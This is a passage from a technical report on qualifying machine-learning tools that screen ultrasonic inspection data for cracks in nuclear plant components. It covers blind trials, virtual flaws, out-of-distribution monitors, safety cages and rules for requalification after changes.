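That assumption is reasonable for the strength of an echo but less so for a learned model, which might miss one crack in 50, whatever its depth, because of its unusual shape. The curve would not show these misses. Nobody has tested a crack deeper than 3.5 mm. If the developers extend the curve past that depth, it reaches 99.9% detection at about 5 mm, which appears to meet the required miss rate of 1 in 1,000 but is based on the formula rather than on trial results.

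### Artificial flaws in real recordings

Few plants could afford test pieces with 140 real cracks. ENIQ says realistic test pieces are expensive and slow to make and can include only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. Engineers can produce more cases by editing recordings to create "virtual flaws". They isolate the echo of a real crack in a test piece, make it stronger or weaker, and add it to a recording of flaw-free metal.

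EPRI trained its model for reactor lids on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components and on virtual flaws. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning allows such methods if the developers describe and justify them, either by physical reasoning or by showing how the results change as they vary the artificial data. However, in 2021 Ramuhalli and colleagues found it unclear whether altered data helped models handle new cases.

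Trials can use virtual flaws to test whether a tool finds the same crack against many backgrounds. But like other altered copies, 500 virtual flaws made from 10 real cracks count as only 10 cracks.

Editing may also leave traces in the recordings. If the developers and the qualification body use the same editing software, the tool could learn to recognise these traces instead of the cracks, and the blind trial would score its detections as correct. The qualification body can check for this by pasting patches of defect-free metal into some recordings in the same way and seeing whether the tool flags them.

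### A trial on dissimilar metal welds

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) tested Box, a commercial tool made by the Finnish company Trueflaw. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The tool had to find flaws in dissimilar metal welds, which join two different metals, such as a reactor's steel nozzle and a stainless-steel pipe. These welds are hard to inspect because their coarse grains scatter and bend the sound waves used to inspect them.

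PNNL used mock-ups of plant components with flaws built in. Most were pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across, and one was 36 inches across. The flaws were mainly thermal fatigue cracks, which form under repeated heating and cooling, along with a few notches cut by electrical discharge. Most of the flaws ran around the pipe. The researchers scanned each weld from both sides, using the same procedure that had produced the tool's training data. They left out scans of cast stainless steel because no applicable procedure existed.

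An inspector with the highest grade of certification compared each of the tool's reports with the known flaws, using these rules:

| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| The report correctly identifies a flaw | Detection |
| The report marks a place with no flaw | False call |
| The report repeats a flaw already counted, or has zero size in every direction | Rejected, and not counted |
| No report identifies the flaw | Miss |

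In one example, the tool made six reports on a piece with two flaws. Two counted as detections, three were repeats and one had zero size. The grading involved some judgement because the location data were too limited to set a fixed tolerance for the distance between a report and a flaw.

The version that PNNL received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies a total of 40. The 95% bounds on the detection rate were 81.5% and 99.2%, so the true miss rate for flaws like these could be from about 1% to 19%. It is hard to judge how serious the misses were without knowing the size of each missed flaw.

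The result for false calls is harder to interpret because Elen and colleagues report a false-call probability of 44% without giving its denominator. They also report a precision of 0.44, which means that 44% of the reports they counted were real flaws. At that precision, the tool made nearly 50 false calls along with its 37 detections. The number of false calls per metre of sound weld would be more useful to a plant. The mock-ups were full of flaws, whereas almost every weld in a plant is sound, so false calls would outnumber detections by far more there.

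A newer version arrived that summer and found every flaw, but it made more false calls. Elen later reported the same pattern in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. The newer version may not have been better at recognising flaws. Such models typically score each area and report those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold finds more flaws but also produces more false calls. Researchers would have to compare the two versions at the same false-call rate to tell whether recognition had improved.

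Detecting all 40 flaws shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 7%, assuming the flaws are independent. Both versions also processed the same recordings, so the second result is good evidence only if the developers learned nothing about the first that could help them.

The figures are interim. Elen planned to calculate POD curves, test virtual flaws and find out whether models need retraining for individual sites. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists another presentation on commercially available tools in January, and in June PNNL (2026) said its evaluation of an AI screening tool was still under way.

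### A qualification in Sweden

Trueflaw and EPRI had more success with the tubes in reactor lids. According to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, the Ringhals plant in Sweden first used their system on 3 June 2025. This was the first use of machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection at a nuclear plant. The Swedish Qualification Centre had issued the qualification.

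The plant's owner, Vattenfall, gave the tool a demanding role, screening all the data before any analyst sees them. Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish body reviewed and approved them. EPRI's *Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* (2025) reports that the qualification also used simulated defects.

Sweden kept both open and blind trials. In the blind trial, according to EPRI Journal, the model first had to find every flaw without help. The analysts then took their own test, with the flagged areas marked and the complete data available, and all of them passed. This order suits a filter because an alert analyst can't make up for a weak model in the first stage.

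The published accounts don't give the number of flaws or analysts, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound on the detection rate. If there were 20 flaws, finding them all would show a detection rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. The accounts also come largely from organisations that developed the tool or had it qualified, and they don't show how well the same analysts would have done without it.

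### How far a pass extends

Trueflaw's tools passed on one type of component, but versions tested a few months earlier or later missed flaws or raised many false calls on another. This is to be expected because each type of component has its own model and training data. A pass is evidence for the version, component, flaw types and inspection procedure in the trial, not for the supplier's other models. In the US laboratories' own experiments, models moved from one specimen to another sometimes failed badly.

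Under ENIQ's rules, a certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid indefinitely, but the plant must submit any technical change to the qualification body. Retraining the model is clearly such a change. If experience at the plant differs from the trial results, the body must update its file and assess the consequences. Personnel certificates should expire after a set time, and ENIQ accepts that no qualification can guarantee how well someone will perform in a given inspection.

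ENIQ expects a learned tool to be more dependable in this respect, performing as well in real inspections as it did in the trial. The model itself is frozen, but the recordings it analyses can change. A new probe, a rougher surface or a different welder may produce echoes that were rare in the training data, and the model may then do worse than it did in the trial.

ENIQ advises plants to watch the false-call rate for early signs of this. Suppose the crack detector examines 10,000 welds a year, of which 10 are cracked, and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If unfamiliar recordings double that rate, false calls will rise from about 100 a year to 200, and inspectors will notice within months. A rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 10% would be harder to notice, because the tool would miss only about one crack a year, and the plant might not find out until a pipe leaked.

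A rise in false calls warns of a change only if that change makes undamaged metal look suspicious. If a worn probe or too little gel weakens every echo, the model will probably flag fewer areas, including fewer cracks. Plants should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in false calls as promptly as a rise.

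## Experiments with unfamiliar inputs and the monitors meant to catch them

In June 2025, Elen and colleagues presented their results for the commercial weld tool along with results for networks they had trained on one piece of steel and tested on another. They trained one network on ultrasonic images of a flat stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on a section of stainless-steel pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks. Of the 480 test images, 128 showed part of a crack and 352 showed sound metal. The network classified every image as sound, so its accuracy was 73% even though it missed all the cracks.

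A network trained on images from the same plate did far better on a different pipe with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. It flagged 262 of the 270 flawed images and none of the 327 sound ones. A second type of network flagged all but one of the flawed images, but also 56% of the sound ones.

The 128 missed images come from only three cracks, so they are weak evidence about cracks in general. But a good result on one specimen evidently does not reliably predict the result on another.

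### New steel, new probes and new settings

Sun and colleagues had run a fuller set of experiments on the same plate and pipes in 2023. They trained a network on images of the plate from a probe that sends shear waves into the steel at 45°, then varied what they tested it on.

| Test images | Flawed images found | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Another plate with similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
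| The pipe with saw cuts and cracks | 89% | 14% |
| The pipe section with three cracks | 31% | 8% |
| The training plate, scanned at 60° or 70° | 0% | 0% |
| The training plate, scanned with a longitudinal-wave probe | 35% | 0% |
| The other three specimens, scanned with that probe | 0% | 0% |
| The other plate, with the edges of the images left on | 0% | 0% |
| Two joints between dissimilar metals | 7% and 2% | 2% and 0% |

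On the pipe section where the 2025 network found none of the flawed images, this network found 31% of them. Its accuracy was 76%, close to the 2025 network's, so the accuracy figures alone barely show the difference.

The switch from saw cuts to cracks does not seem to explain the poor result, because the network found 83% to 100% of the images of each crack in the other pipe. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, also report that training on saw cuts carried over well to cracks, but they used four stainless-steel specimens with the same two types of flaw, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Sun and colleagues suggest that the result was poor because the cracks in the pipe section were fairly small and were on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld's coarse grains.

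The position of the cracks is a plausible reason for the misses, but their size isn't. The deepest of the three went through 66% of the wall, and the network found it in only 16% of its images. In the other pipe, the network found a crack that was only 15% deep, and did so in every image. Three cracks are too few to establish the cause, but a smooth POD curve would hide this sort of result.

Adding images of the second plate to the training data raised detection on the pipe section from 31% to 95%, but it also raised the share of flaw-free images flagged from 8% to 50%. A network trained on the pipe section's own cracks did worse, missing every flaw in the other pipe and flagging 99% of the flaw-free images of one plate. The effect of the beam angle was also hard to predict. A network trained on images taken at 70° worked fairly well on images taken at 45°, and Sun and colleagues could not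 explain why.

Nobody could have spotted these failures from the answers alone. Sun and colleagues point out that a network gives a result for any input, and that in a plant, unlike in a laboratory, nobody knows the right answer to compare it with.

### Why a model can be confident about something it has never seen

A network that sorts images into "crack" and "sound" calculates a raw score for each answer, then converts the two scores into confidences that add up to 100%. The usual conversion is a formula called softmax:

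confidence in "sound" = eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ)

Here s and c are the raw scores for "sound" and "crack". If s is 3 and c is 1, the confidence in "sound" is 88%. The formula has no term for an unfamiliar input, so the two confidences would add up to 100% even for a photograph of a bicycle.

Training sets a boundary between the two groups of training images, which then divides all possible images, including the vast majority that resemble nothing in the training data. Raw scores often keep growing with distance from the boundary, so an unfamiliar image can get a higher confidence than a familiar one. If the gap between the scores grows from 2 to 6, the confidence rises from 88% to 99.8%. A network that has learned to detect the strong echo of a saw cut may therefore label a crack with a weak echo as sound metal with very high confidence.

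### Kinds of change

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data used to train and test the model.

| Change | Example for the crack detector | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | A rougher pipe surface scatters the sound | A measurement of the surface |
| New kind of object | Branching cracks appear, and the training data had only straight ones | A comparison with the training images |
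| Sensor change | A technician fits a 60° probe, or an update changes how software crops the images | A check of part numbers and software versions |
| Gradual drift | The probe wears, and its echoes weaken a little every month | A comparison of this month's images with those from the test |

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish covariate shifts from semantic shifts in their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. New conditions and sensor changes usually cause covariate shifts. A semantic shift changes the right answers themselves, because a new class of object appears or someone redefines an old one. They add that a system may have to respond differently to the two. A car that meets a blurred road sign could slow down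 and look again, but looking again won't help with a sign that its developers never included.

An input can also be unfamiliar without leaving the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training pictures for the detector to learn. The way developers trained the detector may also have kept it from learning a sign that appeared in plenty of pictures, and a monitor may classify this sign as familiar.

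### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor is a separate check that inputs or outputs stay within stated limits during operation. Most monitors for unfamiliar inputs score each input and reject it if the score crosses a threshold. For the crack detector, a rejected image would go to an inspector.

The simplest score is the network's confidence. The monitor takes the higher of the two softmax values and rejects the image if that value is below a threshold such as 90%. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails whenever the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Softmax also discards information because it depends only on the difference between the raw scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same confidence as scores of 13 and 11, even if no training image produced a score as high as 13. Some monitors therefore use the raw scores directly.

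A monitor can instead measure how far an image is from the training data. It does not compare pixels, because two scans of the same weld can differ in every pixel. It compares features, the numbers that the network calculates from an image in its inner layers before it reaches an answer. The developers run all the training images through the finished network and record the features. For each class, they calculate the average of each feature and how the features vary together. For a new image, the monitor then calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

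d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of the new image's features, μ is the list of average features for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. The monitor rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away.

The matrix makes the distance larger for unusual combinations of values. For example, two features might both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). An image with the values 2 and 2 has an unremarkable distance of about 2.1, while an image with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9. Each value is equally common on its own, so a check on each feature's range would treat the two images alike.

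However, the distance depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. If the network never learned to represent faint echoes, a crack that echoes faintly will have nearly the same features as sound metal, so it will be close to the average for "sound".

Reconstruction error avoids this dependence by using a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor averages the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images over all pixels and rejects the original if the average is too high.

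Small differences may barely change that average. Sun and colleagues used images of 400 by 200 pixels, or 80,000 pixels each. If an unfamiliar echo covers 80 pixels, and the error there is 50 times the normal level, the average error rises by only about 5%. Hodge and colleagues also report that reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the familiar data, and that combining it with a Mahalanobis distance improves accuracy.

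The last method is to train several networks on the same task, with different starting numbers or different designs, and compare their answers. They have all learned to answer correctly on the training data, but their answers may differ on other inputs. If five networks estimate the chance of a crack at 2%, 5%, 40%, 71% and 90%, an inspector should look at the weld. If all five estimate 2%, they could still be wrong. Patel and Jung's four networks often agreed on reports that were counted as wrong. Hodge and colleagues consider such methods adequate for testing a model before release and for functions with a low SIL, but not for monitoring most safety-critical functions in service.

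### Scores for monitors, and the cost of false rejections

Researchers evaluate a monitor by giving it a mixture of normal and unfamiliar inputs. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the monitor gives a random unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC is useful for comparing methods but does not measure performance at any particular threshold. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when developers set its threshold to accept 95% of normal ones.

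A monitor that accepts 95% of normal inputs rejects the other 5%. A tool that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so the monitor would wrongly reject 72 normal inputs a day, or one every 20 minutes. If an inspector needs five minutes to check each one, the checks would take six hours a day.

Developers can raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs. The table shows a hypothetical monitor whose novelty scores follow a bell curve. On average, slightly unfamiliar inputs score 1.5 standard deviations above normal ones, and very unfamiliar inputs score 4 above. The AUROC is 86% for the slightly unfamiliar inputs and 99.8% for the very unfamiliar ones.

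| Normal inputs rejected | Wrong rejections a day | Slightly unfamiliar inputs missed | Very unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 56% | 1% |
| 1% | 14 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 94% | 18% |

An AUROC of 86% sounds respectable, yet at every threshold in the table this monitor misses more than half of the slightly unfamiliar inputs.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how often such inputs occur. Suppose that 1% of the dangerous cracks are in slightly unfamiliar welds, and that the model misses half of those. These misses add 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, five times the 0.1% the plant can allow. If the monitor is set to reject 5% of normal inputs, and an inspector finds every crack in the rejected welds, the remaining misses still add 0.28 points. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's, which is optimistic if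 both use the same features.

Hodge and colleagues want developers to state such figures as requirements at the start, including the maximum false alarm rate allowed at a required detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust detector".

### How well the methods work

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao of several monitors that use a trained network's outputs or gradients. No monitor was best for all datasets and models. The best overall was the simplest, which uses the network's highest softmax confidence. This is slightly discouraging, because a network can easily be confident and wrong.

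The monitors' main weakness is with unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, which researchers call near-out-of-distribution. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap in performance between near and far inputs as an open problem. A monitor for the crack detector would probably reject a photograph of a bicycle, but it would have more trouble with a crack that differs from the training cracks only in the shape of its tip, which is the case that matters to a plant. Hodge and colleagues explain that inputs with very different meanings can still have similar features, since a new object can have the same texture or shape as a familiar one.

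Large general-purpose models may help detect unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment in the review, Fort and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to detect unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. But they gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a plant can't do for flaws nobody has thought of. Hodge and colleagues warn that the accuracy of such models can collapse with slight noise or small changes in the setting. They also warn that a method sensitive enough to notice subtle new objects tends to be less robust to harmless variation.

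Mislabelled training data weaken monitors too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 monitoring methods on networks trained with unreliable labels, and the methods became clearly worse at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many could not distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that the network had misclassified.

All these results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. The established benchmarks that Hodge and colleagues list consist of images, and other fields still lack standard test sets. A developer therefore can't apply a monitor's published score to ultrasonic data. The monitor needs a trial with the plant's probe, on unfamiliar welds that the developers did not use to set the threshold.

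### Slow changes

Drift is hard to see one image at a time, because each image may look normal. Suppose that wear shifts the average novelty score of the crack detector's images by 0.3 standard deviations. A monitor that rejected 72 normal images a day will now reject about 129. Someone who keeps a daily count of rejections will notice the increase.

Engineers can look for such changes by comparing groups of images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test draws a curve for each group that gives the share of images with a score below each value, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With 500 independent images from the original test and 500 from this month, a gap above about 8.6 percentage points would occur by chance only one time in 20. The shift in the example produces a gap of about 12 points, so the test would probably catch it. (A plant that runs the test every week should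 still expect two or three false alarms a year.)

If the 500 images come from only 20 welds, a large gap may just mean that this month's welds were different. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time spans at once, because a lamp can fail in a second while other conditions change over months.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

A monitor can measure the conditions in which the tool is working, without examining the image, and compare them with the limits of the operational design domain. This is by far the best defence against a 60° probe fitted by mistake. A statistical method may or may not detect that the images are unfamiliar, but a conventional program can read the probe's part number and prevent the tool from starting.

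Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a camera-based detector that looks for people on the ground while an air taxi comes in to land. According to *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023), they aimed to study the safety of machine learning in aviation more than to build a better detector, and they flew tests to gather training and validation data. DLR's *Safe landing on vertiport* explains that a monitor checks in flight whether conditions such as the camera angle match those under which the detector was trained. It also checks operational limits, such as a geofence (a virtual boundary that the aircraft may not cross), so that emergency measures can begin if necessary.

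The camera angle matters because a person seen from directly above appears as little more than a head and shoulders. Altitude also matters because a person at twice the distance covers a quarter as many pixels. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude among the parameters that such a monitor might check, along with light, rain, snow, fog and time of day. For example, an operator might permit flights only between 10 am and 2 pm.

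The researchers built the monitor from several smaller ones, each checking different parameters, and demonstrated it in flight. The results suggested that it could support the performance and safety of the operation. That is encouraging, but a demonstration can't establish how often such a monitor would accept a view that the detector can't handle.

Conditions can be within limits while the image is unfamiliar. An image of a person in a silver emergency blanket, taken at noon from the right altitude and camera angle, would pass every check on conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based landing, describes the general problem that the limits engineers set for the whole system do not always match the limits of the data the model learned from. Monitoring conditions and monitoring images therefore complement each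 other.

Engineers also have to decide where to set the limits. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from the hazard of a self-parking car failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace it back to conditions that sensors can measure. For instance, they divide fog into five grades by visibility, with the worst below 60 metres, and count rain as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour. While the car is moving, a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, combines the current readings with evidence about the data and the model. It continually estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

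They then refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, which is riskier. One of the resulting rules excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light and fog. Another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions, provided the rain is no heavier than 1.84 cm an hour. These rules contradict each other. Readable limits are useful because an engineer can notice such a contradiction at once, but only if someone reads them.

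### The safety cage

A safety cage is one way to respond when a monitor rejects an input. Conventional software surrounds the learned model and takes over with a simple, safe action if the model's input, its output or the state of the machine goes outside set limits. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), by the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, recommends this design. The handbook distinguishes warning states from catastrophic states and does not cover software of the highest criticality.

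For the saw that has to stop when a person comes within two metres, a cage might work as follows:

1. The camera sends an image to the model and, in parallel, to the monitor.
2. The monitor checks that the image arrived on time, that the light is within limits, and that the image is not too unfamiliar.
3. If any check fails, the cage treats the area as occupied, whatever the model's answer.
4. A relay cuts the power and the brake stops the blade.
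5. The saw stays off until a person has inspected the area and restarted it.

The monitor also has to be quick. Suppose a person two metres from the blade walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, and the blade takes one second to stop. The person reaches the blade in 1.25 seconds, so the camera, model, monitor and relay have a quarter of a second in total to respond. To avoid false stops, a developer might make the monitor wait for ten unfamiliar images in a row before it stops the blade. At 20 images a second, that takes half a second, and the person reaches the blade while it is still turning.

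A monitor can also check the machine's state instead of the input images. Hodge and colleagues describe work by Musau and colleagues, who added switching logic and a separate safety controller to a learned controller. The software calculates which states the system could reach in the next few moments and switches to the safety controller if any of them might be unsafe. It does this whether the learned controller went wrong because of an unfamiliar input or for some other reason.

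This works best when a wrong answer has physical signs that a simple rule can detect, and when a safe action is available. Many machines with moving parts meet both conditions. An air taxi can't simply stop, so its safe action might be to climb and try again, which uses energy and has its own hazards. For the crack detector, the safe action is easy because an inspector can examine the weld, but a wrong answer has no such signs. If the model wrongly passes a weld as sound, no other instrument in the plant can detect the error until the weld leaks. A cage can enforce the right probe and settings, but it can't check the model's answer.

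### What the monitors still miss

Even with all of these monitors, a tool can give a wrong answer about an input that looks familiar. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe", since a model can be wrong about ordinary inputs and right about unfamiliar ones. The blind trials measure errors on ordinary inputs, and a novelty monitor cannot compensate for a poor result in those trials.

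Other dangerous inputs look normal, so monitors cannot detect them. A crack too tight to return an echo produces the same image as undamaged metal, and every method will accept it. Echo depths calculated with the wrong speed of sound may also look normal. The plant needs another measurement for these cases, such as an X-ray or a scan of the reference block.

Developers can put a confidence limit on how often the monitors miss branching cracks, or any other kind of unfamiliar input on their list, by testing enough examples. They cannot do this for all unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can draw a random sample of things that nobody has thought of. Evidence about those can come only from plants where the tool is already running.

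## Trials and records from working plants

Plants can start gathering that evidence before they depend on a tool. In parallel running, the tool analyses the same live data as the inspectors, but the plant acts only on the inspectors' findings, so a crack that the tool misses does no harm if the inspectors find it. The comparison is fair only if the tool and the inspectors work without each other's results, since an inspector who knows that the tool has marked a weld will look harder at it.

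Suppose the crack detector runs alongside the inspectors for a year on 10,000 welds. The inspectors find 10 cracks, and the tool finds the same 10 but wrongly flags 100 sound welds. These results give a fairly precise estimate of the false-call rate, which is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. But 10 cracks are too few to estimate the miss rate well. Collecting the required 2,995 would take about 300 years at this plant, or 10 years at 30 such plants that all run the same frozen model.

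### A trial on a reactor lid

EPRI ran a parallel trial at a volunteer US nuclear plant in early 2022 and described it in a technical brief that October. The plant's usual contractor, which held the required qualification, analysed ultrasonic data from the reactor lid in the traditional way. A second team, made up of EPRI analysts and the tool's developer, analysed the same data with the tool. The teams communicated only as the utility's lead inspection staff directed.

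The 78 tubes that pass through the lid produced 4.4 miles of data. The tool flagged 463 feet of this, or about 2%. EPRI's analysts reviewed only the flagged parts, at about four minutes per tube, and reached the same results as the contractor.

They also recorded what triggered each flag. About 56% of the flags came from strong echoes at the weld or from mechanical marks, which an inspector should look at anyway. About 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube, and EPRI counts only these as false. In the study of dissimilar metal welds, PNNL's inspector counted any report where there was no flaw as a false call, so the 13% can't be compared with PNNL's figures.

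The agreement with the contractor is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how often the tool misses relevant locations. EPRI does not say how many the lid had. If there were five, finding them all would rule out only miss rates above 45%.

Qualified contractors can also be wrong. The brief describes another US plant where inspectors overlooked or misinterpreted flaws at several examinations in a row. EPRI later ran the tool on the recordings from those examinations, and it flagged every flawed region each time. This result favours the tool, but it also shows why agreement between two teams proves little, since both may have missed the same crack.

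EPRI has an interest in the outcome. It developed the tool with Trueflaw, the company behind Box, and the partners had announced the trial's success months earlier, in Trueflaw's *AI evaluation of ultrasonic test data successfully completed during field trials* (2022). EPRI ran the trial, wrote the report and used it to look for more host plants. A notice at the end of the brief says that EPRI did not prepare it under its quality programme for US nuclear regulations. In a later guide (2025), EPRI promotes the tool to all nuclear plants and says that one trial cut the review from four days to four hours. The brief had compared four hours with "nearly three days", so either the guide refers to a different trial or it overstates the saving. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the contractor did work independently, but a plant should want someone with no stake in the tool to reproduce them.

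### Retraining on three files

Before the inspection, EPRI's team practised using the tool on recordings from the plant's previous outage. The tool flagged about 5% of the data, including the places where the plant had made repairs. It also kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model for this condition on site, using three of the files, and the share of flagged data fell to 2%.

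The original training data presumably contained few tubes with this condition. Three files were probably enough because the condition looks similar from tube to tube. The old recordings included the three training files, so the drop to 2% on them is weaker evidence than the 2% on the new recordings. But the new recordings presumably came from the same 78 tubes, which makes this test similar to the tests of familiar bearings under a different load. The results show that the retraining worked for this lid but give little evidence about other lids.

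A model that learns to ignore an echo at the end of a tube may also learn to ignore a crack there. The team tested the retrained model on benchmark data and found no loss of detection. That was the right check, but it covered only the kinds of flaw in the benchmark. If none of those flaws was close to the harmless echo, the check could not have shown whether the model had learned to miss cracks there.

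EPRI's own proposal for qualification would rule out such retraining. The qualification body would receive the model in advance, and any later change would invalidate the qualification. Retraining on even three files could change the model's answers on any image, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses on all of them. Under this rule, the plant would have had to use the original model for the outage and have people review roughly 700 more feet of data. That seems a small amount of extra work for knowing which model the trial had tested. The developers could then submit the retrained version for qualification before the next outage.

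### From trials to credited inspections

A credited inspection is one that counts towards what the regulator requires. The 2022 trial did not count, because the contractor's analysis remained the official one. The tool has since become part of credited inspections at Ringhals in Sweden, after the qualification described earlier. (Virkkunen (2025), in *Tekoäly tarkastuksissa*, dates the first of these to May 2025, slightly before the 3 June that ASNT gives. Virkkunen is Trueflaw's chief executive.)

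The United States has moved more slowly. According to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (August 2026), the tool is qualified for two Swedish reactors, Ringhals 3 and 4, while utilities at three US plants use it to check their contractors' work. EPRI's 2025 guide requires no qualification for this use, but ENIQ wants the tool qualified even when it is used as a separate check.

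Neither country has yet produced a public record of how well the tool performs over several years. EPRI Journal reports that Ringhals used the tool in two consecutive outages and saved time, but does not report how many flaws the tool found or whether any it missed were discovered later.

Accounts of other deployments can report just as few results. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes a tool that Sandia National Laboratories is introducing to inspect ceramic parts for nuclear weapons. Inspectors there spend up to an hour examining each part under a microscope for cracks, chips and voids. Project leader Jesse Adamczyk estimates that manual visual inspection in industry is about 80% effective, and the team aims to find more than 99% of defects.

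That figure is a goal, and showing that the tool meets it would require testing it on 299 defective parts without a miss. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren (2024) of the US Air Force Research Laboratory writes that engineering decisions require statistical bounds of this kind. The labels for those parts would also have to come from a better source than inspectors who overlook one defect in five. Sandia's operators confirm or override the tool's findings in a web application, so Sandia could publish how often they override it each month, which would be more useful than the target.

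### Monitoring after approval

Once a plant relies on a tool, it needs a way to tell when conditions have drifted from those in the trial. The share of data that the tool flags is one of the easiest signs to measure. At the US plant where inspectors had missed flaws, most recordings came from an inspection setup that was rare in the training data. The tool flagged 13% of the data there, compared with 2% in the field trial, yet it still found every flawed region. Some of the extra flags were on the flaws themselves, but EPRI also attributes the higher rate to the unfamiliar setup. This fits ENIQ's expectation that false calls rise before misses do.

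Someone has to decide in advance how large a rise in false calls warrants an investigation. If the crack detector makes 100 false calls a year and the plant inspects at a steady pace, the detector will average about 8 a month. Investigating any month with 17 or more would lead to a needless investigation about once in 15 years. If the false-call rate doubled, the monthly count would reach 17 about half the time. A fall is harder to detect, because even if the rate halved, the plant would record one false call or none in only about 1 month in 12. The plant should therefore also compare yearly totals, where the difference between 100 and 50 is obvious.

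False calls are only an indirect sign of missed cracks. To check detection directly, the plant can keep a locked reference set of known flaws that no developer may see or use for training. The plant needs two versions of this set because they reveal different problems.

One test runs the frozen model on stored recordings, where it should repeat its earlier answers every time. If it doesn't, someone has changed the software, the settings or the model file. But this test can't reveal drift, because the stored recordings don't change. A worn probe could be missing half the cracks in the plant while the model gets a perfect score on recordings from five years ago.

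The second version consists of metal pieces with real cracks, which inspectors scan again with the probes currently in use. Suppose the plant has 60 such cracks. If the detection rate has fallen to 95%, a yearly test has a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. If it has fallen to 99%, the miss rate is still ten times the permitted level, but the test has only a 45% chance of producing a miss. The plant can learn more by comparing the model's raw score for each crack with last year's, since a score can fall towards the threshold for years before the tool misses anything.

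### Which changes need a new qualification

The effect of a change on the tool's answers matters more than its size. ENIQ asks for the software's version number and a system for managing revisions, so that the plant can tell when something has changed. For the crack detector, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model, even on three files | Any answer may change | Hold a new blind trial |
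| The plant raises the threshold for flagging | False calls fall and misses rise | Have the qualification body recalculate the trial results at the new threshold |
| A software update crops or amplifies images differently | Any answer may change, although the model is the same | Process the stored recordings again; treat any difference in the answers as a new version |
| The plant buys a new type of probe | The model receives different images | Scan test pieces with hidden flaws, using the new probe |
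| A technician replaces the computer | None, if all goes well | Run the stored recordings and check that every answer matches |
| Inspectors stop examining the unflagged data | The same misses now go uncorrected | Qualify the tool as a filter |

The last change is easy to overlook because nobody modifies the software. An oversight tool can become a filter when busy people stop doing the full review.

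The formal rules are unfinished. EPRI Journal reported in August 2026 that developing a process to requalify a tool whenever its algorithm changes was still a priority for EPRI's qualification team. The NRC's meeting with industry that January included a presentation on developing a qualification protocol for AI.

### How a filter affects the people who use it

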